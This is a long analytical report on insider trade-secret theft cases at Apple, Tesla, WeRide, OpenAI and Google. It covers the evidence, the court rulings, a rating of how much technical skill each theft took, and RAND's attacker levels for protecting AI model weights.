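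When Apple questioned him on May 2, Zhang at first denied visiting the campus or taking anything. He then admitted downloading project data and sending it by AirDrop to his wife's laptop. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the labs, but said he had done so before his leave began. If that is true, the hardware was not in the box that the cameras recorded.

He fetched the hardware and the laptop from home in less than an hour. Apple found a folder of about 40 gigabytes on the laptop and judged about 60 percent of the computer's data "highly problematic". *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) gives a figure of 24 gigabytes, which is probably 60 percent of the 40.

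Zhang said he had taken the hardware because it might help him in another job at Apple, where he had discussed a transfer. He said he had taken the data because he wanted to study it on his own. In June he told the FBI that he had moved the files to his wife's laptop because he had to return his own laptop and still wanted access to the files. That explanation was more damaging to him because it meant he had intended to keep Apple's files after he left.

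Agents arrested him on July 7 at San Jose airport, past the security checkpoint. His ticket to China was a round trip, although he had bought it at the last minute and news reports often describe him as fleeing.

Prosecutors based the charge on one file, a 25-page set of circuit-board drawings. Zhang pleaded guilty to that single count in August 2022, and Judge Edward Davila sentenced him to 120 days in prison in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). Prosecutors had asked for a one-year sentence to deter other Silicon Valley employees, Law360 (2024) reported. The sentence also included three years of supervised release and $146,984 in restitution, according to 9to5Mac's *Former Apple engineer who stole Project Titan trade secrets sentenced to prison*.

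### Jizhong Chen and Weibao Wang at Apple

Jizhong Chen joined the same project as a hardware engineer in the summer of 2018. On January 11, 2019, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in a restricted work area. The colleague's report led Apple to investigate, according to NBC Bay Area's *Another Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Vehicle Trade Secrets*. Chen let security staff search his personal computer. Prosecutors said he admitted taking the photographs and backing up about 2,000 files, including manuals and schematics, to his own hard drive (Caixin Global, 2019). There were about 100 photographs, according to an FBI affidavit (BNN Bloomberg, 2022).

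Prosecutors alleged that Chen had applied for a job at a self-driving company based in China without telling Apple. He said he was going to China to visit his ill father, and agents arrested him shortly before his flight. He pleaded not guilty, and the case was still pending in August 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg.

Weibao Wang had left Apple two weeks before Zhang resigned, but prosecutors did not charge him until April 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that Wang, a software engineer who also had broad access to the databases, accepted a job in November 2017 with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. He stayed at Apple for more than four more months and did not tell his supervisor where he was going when he resigned.

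In May 2018 Apple reviewed its database logs and found that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company. Prosecutors did not explain why Apple reviewed the logs, but Zhang's case is a likely reason. Apple had begun examining Zhang's activity in the project's databases on May 1, and agents searched both men's homes on June 27.

Wang told the agents he had no plans to travel. At 8:34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and he boarded a flight that left just before midnight.

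According to the indictment, Wang's desktop computer and an external hard drive held the project's entire source code, in a version from around the time he left. He had last opened most of the files named in the charges after joining his new employer. Prosecutors did not describe how he copied them. They dated the source-code count to August 2016, five months after he started at Apple, and the other five counts to April 2018. If the 2016 date is right, he had a copy of the code for about 21 months before Apple noticed anything. The later version on his devices suggests that he copied the code again. These are still allegations, and his flight to China makes a trial unlikely unless he returns.

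### Tesla's suits against Guangzhi Cao and Zoox

Guangzhi Cao, another engineer who left for Xpeng, worked on the neural network behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla sued him on March 21, 2019. It said that Cao was one of only about 40 of its roughly 45,000 employees who could open the neural-network code, and that he could also open the other two collections of code that Autopilot used.

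Tesla alleged that between March and December 2018 he backed up all three collections to his personal iCloud account, where Tesla's rules prohibited storing confidential information. The copies contained more than 300,000 files and folders. In November, while he was looking for another job, he allegedly compressed all the Autopilot code into zip files. His wife mentioned an offer from Xpeng in a message on November 26. In December he allegedly began deleting files from his work laptop, eventually more than 120,000 of them, and disconnected it from iCloud on the 26th. He gave notice on January 3 and cleared his browser history before leaving the next day.

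Tesla became suspicious because Cao had resigned abruptly without saying where he was going, according to Courthouse News. By then at least nine months had passed since the first backup Tesla could date. Tesla did not discover the copying until late February, around the time another employee left for Xpeng. Tesla quoted that employee's texts about Cao's efforts to recruit him.

In his answer to the suit, filed on July 8, 2019, Cao admitted uploading the files but denied that this was trade-secret theft, as Engadget (2019) reported. He also denied using them at Xpeng. His lawyers said he had "made extensive efforts to delete and/or remove any such Tesla files" before leaving, according to Business Insider.

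The deletions are therefore evidence for both sides. Tesla treated them as part of the misconduct, while Cao said he was trying to comply with the rules again. Backing up a work laptop to a personal account can be a careless habit, and the backups began long before the known job offer. The zip files are harder to explain that way because he made them during his job search. The suit later extended to Cao's new employer, Xpeng. TechNode (2020) reported that by May 2020 Tesla was seeking a large volume of Xpeng's internal messages and its code.

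The day before it sued Cao, Tesla sued four other former employees and the self-driving start-up Zoox. It accused the four of stealing information about warehousing, logistics and inventory control, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Sues, Claiming Engineer Stole Autopilot Source Code* (2019). These alleged secrets concerned Tesla's operations rather than its self-driving technology.

### Kun Huang and the WeRide files

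Jing Wang founded WeRide with four others in early 2017 and became its chief executive. Kun Huang was its director of hardware and led a team of 10 to 12 engineers. Both had come from Baidu, a Chinese technology company. In December 2017 Baidu sued Wang and WeRide for trade-secret theft, and WeRide's board removed Wang the following month. WeRide later settled with Baidu.

WeRide alleged that Wang then started a rival, AllRide, and recruited Huang while Huang was still on WeRide's payroll. Wang denied founding or working for AllRide's Chinese affiliate, ZZX, and denied encouraging Huang to leave WeRide.

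Huang needed WeRide's source code for his job. The company encrypted the code and let employees open it only from its own network. In the four months before early May 2018, Huang downloaded more than 400 megabytes on only one day. From May to July, while he was considering other jobs, he did so on at least four days. A colleague then reported that Huang had tried to recruit him. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, confronted Huang on July 31, and they agreed that Huang would leave on August 13.

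On August 7 Huang copied 1,192 files from a shared work laptop to a USB drive. The same day he deleted files from that laptop, cleared its browsing history and erased another laptop that only he used. He said he wanted to remove junk files from the shared laptop, and personal photographs and tax returns from the other.

At that point WeRide was worried about losing staff. According to its lawyers in Quinn Emanuel's *Preliminary Injunction Victory for Autonomous Vehicle and Artificial Intelligence Practice* (2019), it became suspicious about its code later, as it saw press reports linking Wang and Huang to AllRide and then a demonstration of a self-driving car. AllRide showed a video of the car at a recruiting event in Nanjing on October 22, 2018, and an investigator sent by WeRide attended. WeRide sued on November 29.

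### The ten-week argument

The video, less than three minutes long, showed a car with nobody in the driver's seat steering and braking smoothly, using a detailed map, stopping for pedestrians and changing lanes to pass a slower vehicle. Huang had left WeRide exactly ten weeks earlier.

WeRide asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the other side until the case ends. It had to show that it would probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that money could not repair, or at least that it had raised serious questions and had much more to lose than its opponents. In March 2019, in *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, Judge Davila, who later sentenced Zhang, granted the injunction against Huang, AllRide and ZZX but refused one against Wang.

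WeRide had listed ten trade secrets, all of them source code, but its examiners found none of them on the USB drive. Huang said that, as far as he remembered, he had not opened the confidential files on the drive after leaving. Davila still thought WeRide would probably win, because Huang had downloaded more while job-hunting, had copied confidential files and had erased computers the same day. He also noticed that Huang had never denied in his sworn statements that he took or used the listed secrets.

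To argue that the code had reached AllRide's cars, WeRide relied on its retained expert, Matthew Walter, a professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Walter said that engineers develop self-driving software through repeated rounds of building and testing, which a company can't speed up without hiring a very large number of people. In his opinion, AllRide could not have built the features in the video on its own in ten weeks, even if Huang had joined a fully equipped research team.

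AllRide objected that WeRide did not know when AllRide's work had started, and that it might have begun 19 weeks before the event. Davila answered that AllRide presumably knew its own start date but had offered no evidence of it. Huang said he had joined a team already at work, but he did not say how many engineers it had or how long they had been there. AllRide also pointed out that WeRide had boasted on its website of a driverless test five or six weeks after WeRide was founded, but WeRide produced evidence that its early tests were much simpler than what the video showed.

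Citing earlier cases, Davila accepted that implausibly fast development can contribute to a finding of misappropriation, but he also considered other evidence. AllRide had mounted its radar at the front center of the roof, as WeRide did. Walter said this position was unusual, had no inherent advantage and would suit WeRide's code. AllRide replied with a picture of a Waymo car, but Waymo placed its radar farther back. Huang was also a senior figure in AllRide's technical work, so Davila thought AllRide knew, or had reason to know, where any WeRide code had come from.

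The speed argument is reasonable but indirect, because a video shows what a car appears to do and not the code that controls it. Davila had ruled that WeRide's secrets were its code, not the code's functions. The argument was persuasive mainly because AllRide had the facts that could rebut it and did not produce them. It also assumed that the car in the video was making its own decisions, which AllRide later put in doubt.

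The injunction barred Huang and the two companies from using or disclosing WeRide's confidential information and from destroying anything related to the case. Within four days, all three had to name everyone who had received that information, and Huang and AllRide also had to hand over devices for copying. Each side could examine the other's source code. WeRide had to post a $25,000 bond.

That autumn Davila extended the injunction to Wang and two more companies, and barred the defendants from forming new companies, Courthouse News reported. He now thought WeRide would probably prove that Wang controlled AllRide. Wang's wife owned its parent company, Wang received its engineers' weekly reports, and internal documents described him as leading it.

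### How destroyed evidence decided the case

In July 2018, AllRide set its email server to delete every message after 90 days, which it said was to save a few hundred dollars a month. It left the setting on until June 2019, after WeRide had sued and almost three months after the injunction. It didn't tell the court about the deletions until the night before an August hearing, after WeRide had spent weeks demanding documents that no longer existed.

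The lost emails came from the period that mattered most. AllRide recovered between 85 and 582 emails a month from 15 employees' accounts for July 2018 through February 2019, compared with between 4,116 and 8,328 a month for March through August 2019. The missing messages included weekly reports in which Huang had asked the engineers to name the code files they had worked on. AllRide had also deleted individual email accounts, including two of Wang's after the suit began and one of his wife's after the injunction. It wiped the laptops of two departing employees, whom it described as interns. After the injunction, it began using DingTalk, a messaging app that can make messages disappear after they are read.

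The reports might have settled a dispute over whether AllRide had handed over the right code. In June 2019 Yahui Liu, an AllRide engineer testifying for the company, said that the car in the video had detected the slower vehicle ahead, estimated its speed and changed lanes if that vehicle was slow enough. Walter examined the code that AllRide handed over in July and concluded that it could not make such decisions.

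Liu then said the car had used waypoints, a file of preset coordinates, and that AllRide had not kept the file. One of AllRide's experts said the produced code could have performed the lane change with waypoints and a remote control. Another thought publicly available self-driving software could have done it with minor changes.

If the car had followed a preset route, the demonstration would have been much easier to build than it looked, and ten weeks might have been enough. But Liu gave this explanation only after Walter challenged the code, and it did not fit his own description of a car making decisions on the road.

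In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Sanctions* (2020), Davila made no finding on whether AllRide had destroyed the original code or whether the code it produced was a sham. There were serious doubts about the produced code, but no jury could resolve them without the emails. AllRide argued that WeRide could compare its secrets with the produced code, but that comparison would have been useful only if AllRide had produced the code that ran the car in the video.

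Davila also had to decide whether AllRide had meant to deprive WeRide of the evidence. A court-appointed firm, FTI Consulting, could not tell whether AllRide had changed the email setting deliberately, because employees gave inconsistent accounts. The setting alone is weak evidence of intent, since AllRide chose it months before the suit. Davila instead considered AllRide's conduct as a whole and found intent more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard. Some courts require stronger proof before ending a case this way. His inference is strongest for what AllRide did after March 2019, when a court order barred it from destroying evidence.

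Huang's own conduct was harder to excuse. On October 1, 2018, the day WeRide sent Wang a legal warning about his alleged statements to investors, Huang traded in a working personal laptop at an Apple store for a gift card. On March 24 and 25, 2019, just after the injunction and just before he had to surrender his AllRide laptop, he changed more than a thousand source-code files on it. He said the files contained publicly available code. Davila replied that the injunction covered any code he had reviewed or used. Experts for both sides agreed that the remaining code did not work.

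Huang had sworn that he had no dealings with AllRide before August 2, 2018. But an examination of his laptop indicated that he opened an AllRide account on July 24, a few hours after opening WeRide's source-code repository.

AllRide proposed a milder penalty, an instruction that jurors could assume the deleted emails would have hurt its case. Davila thought this was inadequate because WeRide would still have no documents to rebut AllRide's version of events. On April 16, 2020, he struck out the defenses filed by Wang, Huang and AllRide, ordered the clerk to enter a default against all three and made them pay WeRide's costs of pursuing the missing evidence. After a default, defendants normally can no longer dispute the factual claims against them, except the amount of damages. WeRide therefore won on liability without having to prove that its code had ever run in an AllRide car.

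## Recording and photographing instead of copying files: cases at OpenAI and Google

In most of the thefts described so far, a computer recorded the copying, even if nobody read the record for months. Company software records much less when an insider photographs a screen with a phone or hides a recorder in a meeting room, because no file is transferred. A server may still log that an employee opened the document, but that looks like ordinary work. A conversation may never have been in a file. Apple learned of Jizhong Chen's photographs only because a colleague saw him taking them.

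In one of two federal cases from 2026, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. In the other, they accuse Samaneh Ghandali, a former Google engineer, and her husband of photographing his work screen. Most of the public information about both cases is allegation.

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in one of the company's San Francisco buildings. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about September 28 and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Department of Justice's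 *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the criminal complaint. It is unclear what led staff to look behind the television.

The complaint says that people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans, and dealings with governments and business partners. Alfozan's job gave him access to the building, but the complaint says he had no authority to use the room or join the executives' meetings there. Levandowski, Ding and Li, by contrast, used their own logins to open the files they took or allegedly took.

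### How the evidence pointed to Alfozan

Unlike a server log, a recorder behind a television does not link the recording to a user account. The first known link to a person came from OpenAI's security cameras, which showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before staff found the device. That is weak evidence by itself, since employees may walk past a conference room for many reasons.

The allegations about October 5 are more damaging. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that, according to the complaint, Alfozan went into the room and appeared to look behind the television, where staff had found the recorder five days earlier. An innocent visitor would have had little reason to look there. The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room. They allegedly found his wallet, his ID and a second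 recorder similar to the first, which prosecutors call "Recording Device 1".

As further evidence, prosecutors allege that before September 28, Alfozan asked an office productivity tool where to find the company's leaders, which meeting rooms its buildings had and what was on the calendars. They also allege that between September 24 and 30, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked about building a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypting a memory card.

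Kanchwala reports that on September 27 and 28 the questions from that account mentioned the particular device and its MAC address, which identifies a piece of network hardware. If so, they connect the account to the specific recorder behind the television. Prosecutors would still have to prove who typed them. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention any charges against his wife.

According to Lacsina's *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI and fired Alfozan. Federal agents arrested him on October 9.

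### Why he is not charged with theft

Alfozan faces one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty. The maximum sentence is five years, half the maximum for one count of theft of trade secrets.

The charge is probably easier to prove than theft would be. Prosecutors do not have to identify a trade secret discussed in the room, which could be hard if they cannot read the encrypted contents. They could have charged attempted theft without a usable recording, but then they would have had to show that he meant to use OpenAI's secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than OpenAI.

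Officials' public statements have gone further than the charge. U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian said the arrest showed his office's efforts to prosecute "those who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint".

In November prosecutors broadened their allegations, saying investigators had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, according to Borja (2026), in *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. The recorder behind the television was there for only about two days, so some of the recordings may have come from another device or an earlier date.

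Prosecutors also said that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). If so, the case may also involve ordinary file copying. OpenAI had said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). Both statements could be true, since the files could have been confidential material of other kinds.

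### The defense and the custody rulings

But Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's report. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because recordings can be evidence of bugging without showing what Alfozan planned to do with them.

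Alfozan's Saudi connection mattered most in the dispute over whether to keep him in jail. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail because he found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors had told Tse that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. In May, this person allegedly wrote to Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement.

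The messages were allegedly about recruiting Alfozan for a job on a Saudi AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED. An engineer can discuss a job in his home country without offering to spy for that country. Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The tickets are relevant to whether he might flee, but they are little evidence of who put the recorder in the room.

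Tse changed his mind on November 24 and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, and three longtime friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The ruling decided only whether he should wait for trial in jail. Prosecutors can prove the bugging charge without showing any link to Saudi Arabia.

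Judge Chhabria, who presided over Ding's trial, has scheduled Alfozan's for January 20, 2027, after the defense asked for a speedy trial. At the November 17 hearing, he worried that the defense was not getting all the evidence it should. The two sides also disagree over whether the defense may use Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to review the evidence, according to Constantin.

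### Samaneh Ghandali and the Google files

The second case began with file transfers. In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister, Soroor Ghandali. Samaneh worked on chip security at Google, and Soroor was an intern there in the spring of 2022. Khosravi applied to Google more than 40 times without success. From April 2022 he worked for a San Diego company that makes Snapdragon phone processors, a Qualcomm brand. The indictment calls the company Company 2.

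The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that between August 2021 and July 2023 Samaneh sent more than 300 Google files to a messaging service based outside the United States. Some of the channels she used were named after her husband and sister. The alleged trade secrets concerned the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones, including its security design and plans for testing it against attacks. Prosecutors say some of the files later reached Khosravi's work laptop at Company 2 and Soroor's work laptop at a third company, which she joined after her internship.

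Google's data loss prevention system logged transfers to this messaging service, according to the indictment. But the company did not detect Samaneh's uploads until July 2023, almost two years after they allegedly began. A year earlier, it had caught Soroor copying files to a USB drive. She signed an affidavit that she had deleted everything and sent nothing to anyone outside Google, but prosecutors say she had sent more than 35 files to the messaging service.

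Google acted more firmly with Samaneh. An investigator interviewed her on July 27, 2023, and the company cut off her access and fired her in September. On August 18 she signed an affidavit admitting the uploads but denying that she had shared the files. The same day, someone used a laptop linked to the couple to look up how to delete the messaging service and how long a phone company keeps "messages to print out for court".

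### From uploads to photographs

The photographs began five days after that affidavit. On August 23 and 24, prosecutors allege, Samaneh's iPhone took about 20 pictures of Khosravi's computer screens showing Company 2's confidential material. On December 6, 2023, the phone took about 24 pictures of his screens between roughly 10:30 and 11:15 p.m. These pictures allegedly included trade secrets about the security of Snapdragon processors. The photography allegedly continued until March 2024.

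The couple flew to Iran the next day. On December 16, while they were there, someone opened at least 19 of the photographs on Samaneh's MacBook. Khosravi allegedly also opened or downloaded other Company 2 secrets during the trip, although his employer prohibited access to its systems from Iran.

The FBI searched the family's home on March 26, 2024, and found a laptop with Samaneh's username that held more than 800 photographs of screens. The indictment does not allege that Company 2 noticed anyone taking them. Company 2 employed Khosravi until August 2025, about 17 months after the search. The third company hired Samaneh as a security researcher in May 2024, two months after the search and eight months after Google fired her.

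Prosecutors allege that the defendants photographed screens to avoid detection. The timing supports this, because the photography began soon after Google caught Samaneh uploading files. But the couple had lost access to Google's systems by then, and the screens belonged to Khosravi's employer. His alleged downloads in Iran suggest they had not stopped copying files.

The photographs are a smaller part of the charges than some descriptions of the case suggest. Ten of the twelve theft counts concern Google files that the defendants allegedly uploaded or kept on laptops. One count, concerning Company 2's secrets, is based on the photographs. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California wrote in its announcement, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, that the couple had photographed hundreds of screens of Google's and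 Company 2's information. The indictment does not specify how many of the 800 photographs showed Google's material.

The other two counts are conspiracy and obstruction (destroying or hiding evidence). No one is charged with economic espionage. The indictment says the couple opened the photographs in Iran but does not name anyone there who received them. Agents arrested all three defendants on February 19, 2026, and no guilty plea or verdict had been reported by early December.

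### What these methods demand

Both methods require someone to be physically present. If the complaint is right, Alfozan needed nerve to hide a recorder in a room he was not allowed to use, in a building with security cameras, and to go back a week later. Photographing a spouse's screen late at night probably takes much less nerve, especially at home. The indictment does not say where the couple took the pictures, but all three defendants lived together in San Jose.

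The equipment in the Ghandali case was an ordinary iPhone, according to prosecutors. The equipment in Alfozan's case is harder to judge. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the recorder "sophisticated" and asked its own AI models to identify it. The encryption partly supports calling it sophisticated, but the chatbot questions suggest that whoever wrote them needed help with the recorder, and toilet paper is a crude disguise.

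Neither method takes much computing skill, though some of the accused have plenty. Samaneh wrote her doctoral thesis on malicious changes hidden in computer chips, and Khosravi had written an earlier thesis on concealing data inside images. Prosecutors put both titles in the indictment, presumably to suggest expertise in concealment, but they do not allege that the couple used that expertise to take the photographs.

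These methods are also slow. Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files in one day, while the 800 photographs allegedly took up to seven months. A few dozen photographs can capture an important specification, but photography is a poor way to copy a large body of source code. A hidden recorder captures only what people say near it, though that may include plans nobody has written down.

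## How much skill the thefts took

Most of the file copying in these cases took little more computing skill than photographing a screen. Many of the accused were experts in lidar, chips or AI, but they mostly used, or allegedly used, tools that any office worker has.

### A scale from 0 to 3

The scale below rates how much a person needed to know about computers and computer security at each of the five stages: access, gathering, removal, concealment and use. It does not measure how much harm the theft did or how dishonest the person was.

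- 0: ordinary use of permitted tools, such as opening a document with one's own login.
- 1: deliberate but common computer knowledge, such as copying files to a private account or wiping a laptop. Most engineers know how to do these things, and other people could look them up.
- 2: specialist security knowledge, of the kind that people who attack or defend computer systems for a living have.
- 3: original attack work, such as finding a flaw that nobody has reported and writing software to exploit it.

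Taking a photograph and lying also score 0, because neither requires computer knowledge. At the use stage, the rating covers only the security skill needed to open the material or show it to others, not the engineering skill needed to build a product from it. If a person did several things at one stage, the table shows the highest rating among them.

| Person | Access | Gathering | Removal | Concealment | Use | Basis |
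|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Levandowski | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Download, transfer and later opening of one file admitted; a judge found the laptop wiping likely to be proven |
| Linwei Ding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Disputed | Trial evidence; the defense did not deny the copying |
| Xuechen Li | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Alleged by xAI |
| Xiaolang Zhang | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not shown | Guilty plea to one count; other details from an FBI complaint |
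| Jizhong Chen | 0 | 0 | 1 | Not alleged | Not alleged | Alleged by prosecutors |
| Weibao Wang | 0 | Not known | Not known | 0 | 0 | Alleged by prosecutors |
| Guangzhi Cao | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Denied | Uploads admitted; zip files alleged by Tesla |
| Kun Huang | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Not decided | Judge's preliminary findings, then a default |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | Not alleged | Alleged by prosecutors |
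| Samaneh Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Alleged by prosecutors |

No court had to decide how skilled these people were, so the ratings are estimates. They also cover only people who came under suspicion, and a more skillful thief might never have been suspected.

### The ratings most open to dispute

Ding's rating for removal is the hardest to settle. Each step of his notes-app method was simple, but together the steps got hundreds of documents past a monitoring tool at Google. That would deserve a 2 if Ding had known how the tool recognized documents and had chosen the app to defeat it, but the public evidence doesn't show that he did. In December 2023 he also uploaded 66 files that Google's staff noticed, which is surprising if he understood the monitoring well.

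Li's alleged deletion of system logs was probably less skilled than it sounds. These logs are a computer's record of its own activity, and a software engineer is likely to know that they exist and how to delete them. xAI's brief public description does not include which logs he allegedly deleted or how. xAI does not allege that he tampered with the security software that recorded the transfer.

Based on the allegations, Alfozan's recorder is the only item in the table that might rate a 2. Designing a reliable recorder takes real skill in electronics, but following a chatbot's instructions takes much less, and many people encrypt memory cards with existing software. A 2 would also stretch the scale, since electronics and computer security are different specialties.

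Levandowski took about 14,000 files but gets a 0 for gathering, because one checkout copied them all and his colleagues did full checkouts too. He had to look up how to log in. Installing a new operating system on his work laptop took more knowledge, but people often do that to repair computers.

Cao may have needed no skill to remove the material if his laptop backed itself up automatically. In that case, allegedly making the zip files would be the more deliberate step. Huang needed a programmer's knowledge, but no particular understanding of security, to change the source code on a laptop he had to hand over.

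Ghandali and Khosravi are the only people in the table whose training was in security. Their ratings are low because the scale measures what they allegedly did, not what they knew.

### Break-ins, encryption and model weights

Nobody has publicly accused any of these people of breaking into a computer system. They had their own logins, and Khosravi and his wife allegedly photographed screens on a computer his employer had given him. Prosecutors have not explained how Weibao Wang copied Apple's source code, but they say his job gave him broad access to the project's databases.

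Two of them did test the limits of their access, but in ways that required no hacking. Google's logs recorded Ding trying to open documents he had no permission to view, and Alfozan allegedly went into a conference room he had no authority to use.

There is no public evidence that anyone defeated encryption either. Google encrypted the traffic to its design server and WeRide encrypted its source code, but Levandowski and Huang could read the files because they had permission. In Alfozan's case, encryption allegedly kept OpenAI from hearing what was on the recorder.

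No public allegation in these cases specifically describes someone copying an AI model's weights. xAI accused Li of stealing its "entire code base", but a code base does not necessarily include weights. Li has not said what he took, so he may have had some.

Model weights are probably harder for an employee to steal than documents or code. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organization RAND (2024) wrote that the weights of the most advanced models can take up terabytes. One terabyte is about a hundred times what Waymo said Levandowski downloaded. RAND argued that companies can more easily notice or prevent copying on that scale, and that most employees can work with a model without being able to read all its weights. A model's design, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it.

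Model weights are still at risk. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Several of the engineers in the table worked on lidar, circuit boards or chips, so the most valuable material they could reach was drawings and specifications.

### Testing the word "sophisticated"

"Sophisticated" describes much of the technology in these cases but very few of the methods. OpenAI used the word for the recorder in its conference room. That may be accurate, but someone can operate a sophisticated recorder without being able to design one.

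Prosecutors have more often emphasized planning and disloyalty. After the verdict against Ding, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the case as "a calculated breach of trust". "Calculated" is a reasonable word for someone who copied documents for almost a year while looking for work elsewhere, but an act can be planned for a long time and still take little skill. The prosecutors' strongest claim about technique was that Ding had bypassed Google's monitoring. He did get past it for a long time, but that is stronger evidence about the quality of the monitoring than about how well he understood it.

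xAI's complaint against Li, quoted by Keegan, in *Musk’s xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*, accuses him of acting willfully and maliciously. These words can increase the damages, but they concern Li's state of mind and would apply equally to a theft that took no skill at all.

The judges' best-known remarks don't support calling the thefts sophisticated either. Judge Alsup was talking about size when he called Levandowski's offense the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. Judge Chhabria's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" suggests a lack of sophistication, but he may not have been describing the theft itself.

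### RAND's attacker levels

Security specialists at AI companies often discuss attackers using the five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, that RAND defined in 2024. Each level describes the people, time, money and access behind a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
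| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable security professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | None |
| OC3: insiders | Much less expertise and money than a syndicate | No figure | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: leading state-backed groups | 100 people with varied professional experience, for a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
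| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The employees in these cases would count as OC3, because RAND puts insiders in that group whatever their skill. By skill alone, most would rank at OC1 or below, since they showed no professional knowledge of security. They needed little of the knowledge an outside attacker would need, because their logins gave them access to the files.

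RAND put insiders and crime syndicates in the same level, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. This grouping is useful for planning a security budget but misleading as a description of the thieves. RAND's experts scored how feasible each kind of attack was at each level, and the OC3 scores are based on whichever type of attacker is most capable of the attack. A high OC3 score may therefore reflect what a professional criminal gang can do and be a poor guide to what an engineer with a USB drive can do.

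Some companies have adopted this grouping in their commitments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers commit to protecting model weights against "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which is RAND's title for OC3. RAND noted that the measures against the two only partly overlap, so a company could be well protected against outside criminals and still be vulnerable to theft by its own staff.

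RAND revised the framework in July 2026 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which left the five levels unchanged but applied them to the methods and know-how behind AI models. The report lists 44 ways of stealing these, compared with 38 for weights in the earlier report. The additions include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, spying inside an organization's premises, drawing information out of someone in conversation, and risks from former employees.

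A few photographs of a screen or an overheard meeting are nearly useless for stealing weights, but they can reveal a valuable method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported that their experts considered several kinds of attack feasible even for amateurs, mostly because people make mistakes and company procedures are weak. xAI's allegations about Li's job interview at OpenAI are close to an example of a method being revealed in conversation.

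Both reports rely heavily on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the first, only two of whom specialized in insider threats, and 20 experts took part in the study behind the second. The experts consulted in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but their agreement doesn't show how many thefts actually occurred.

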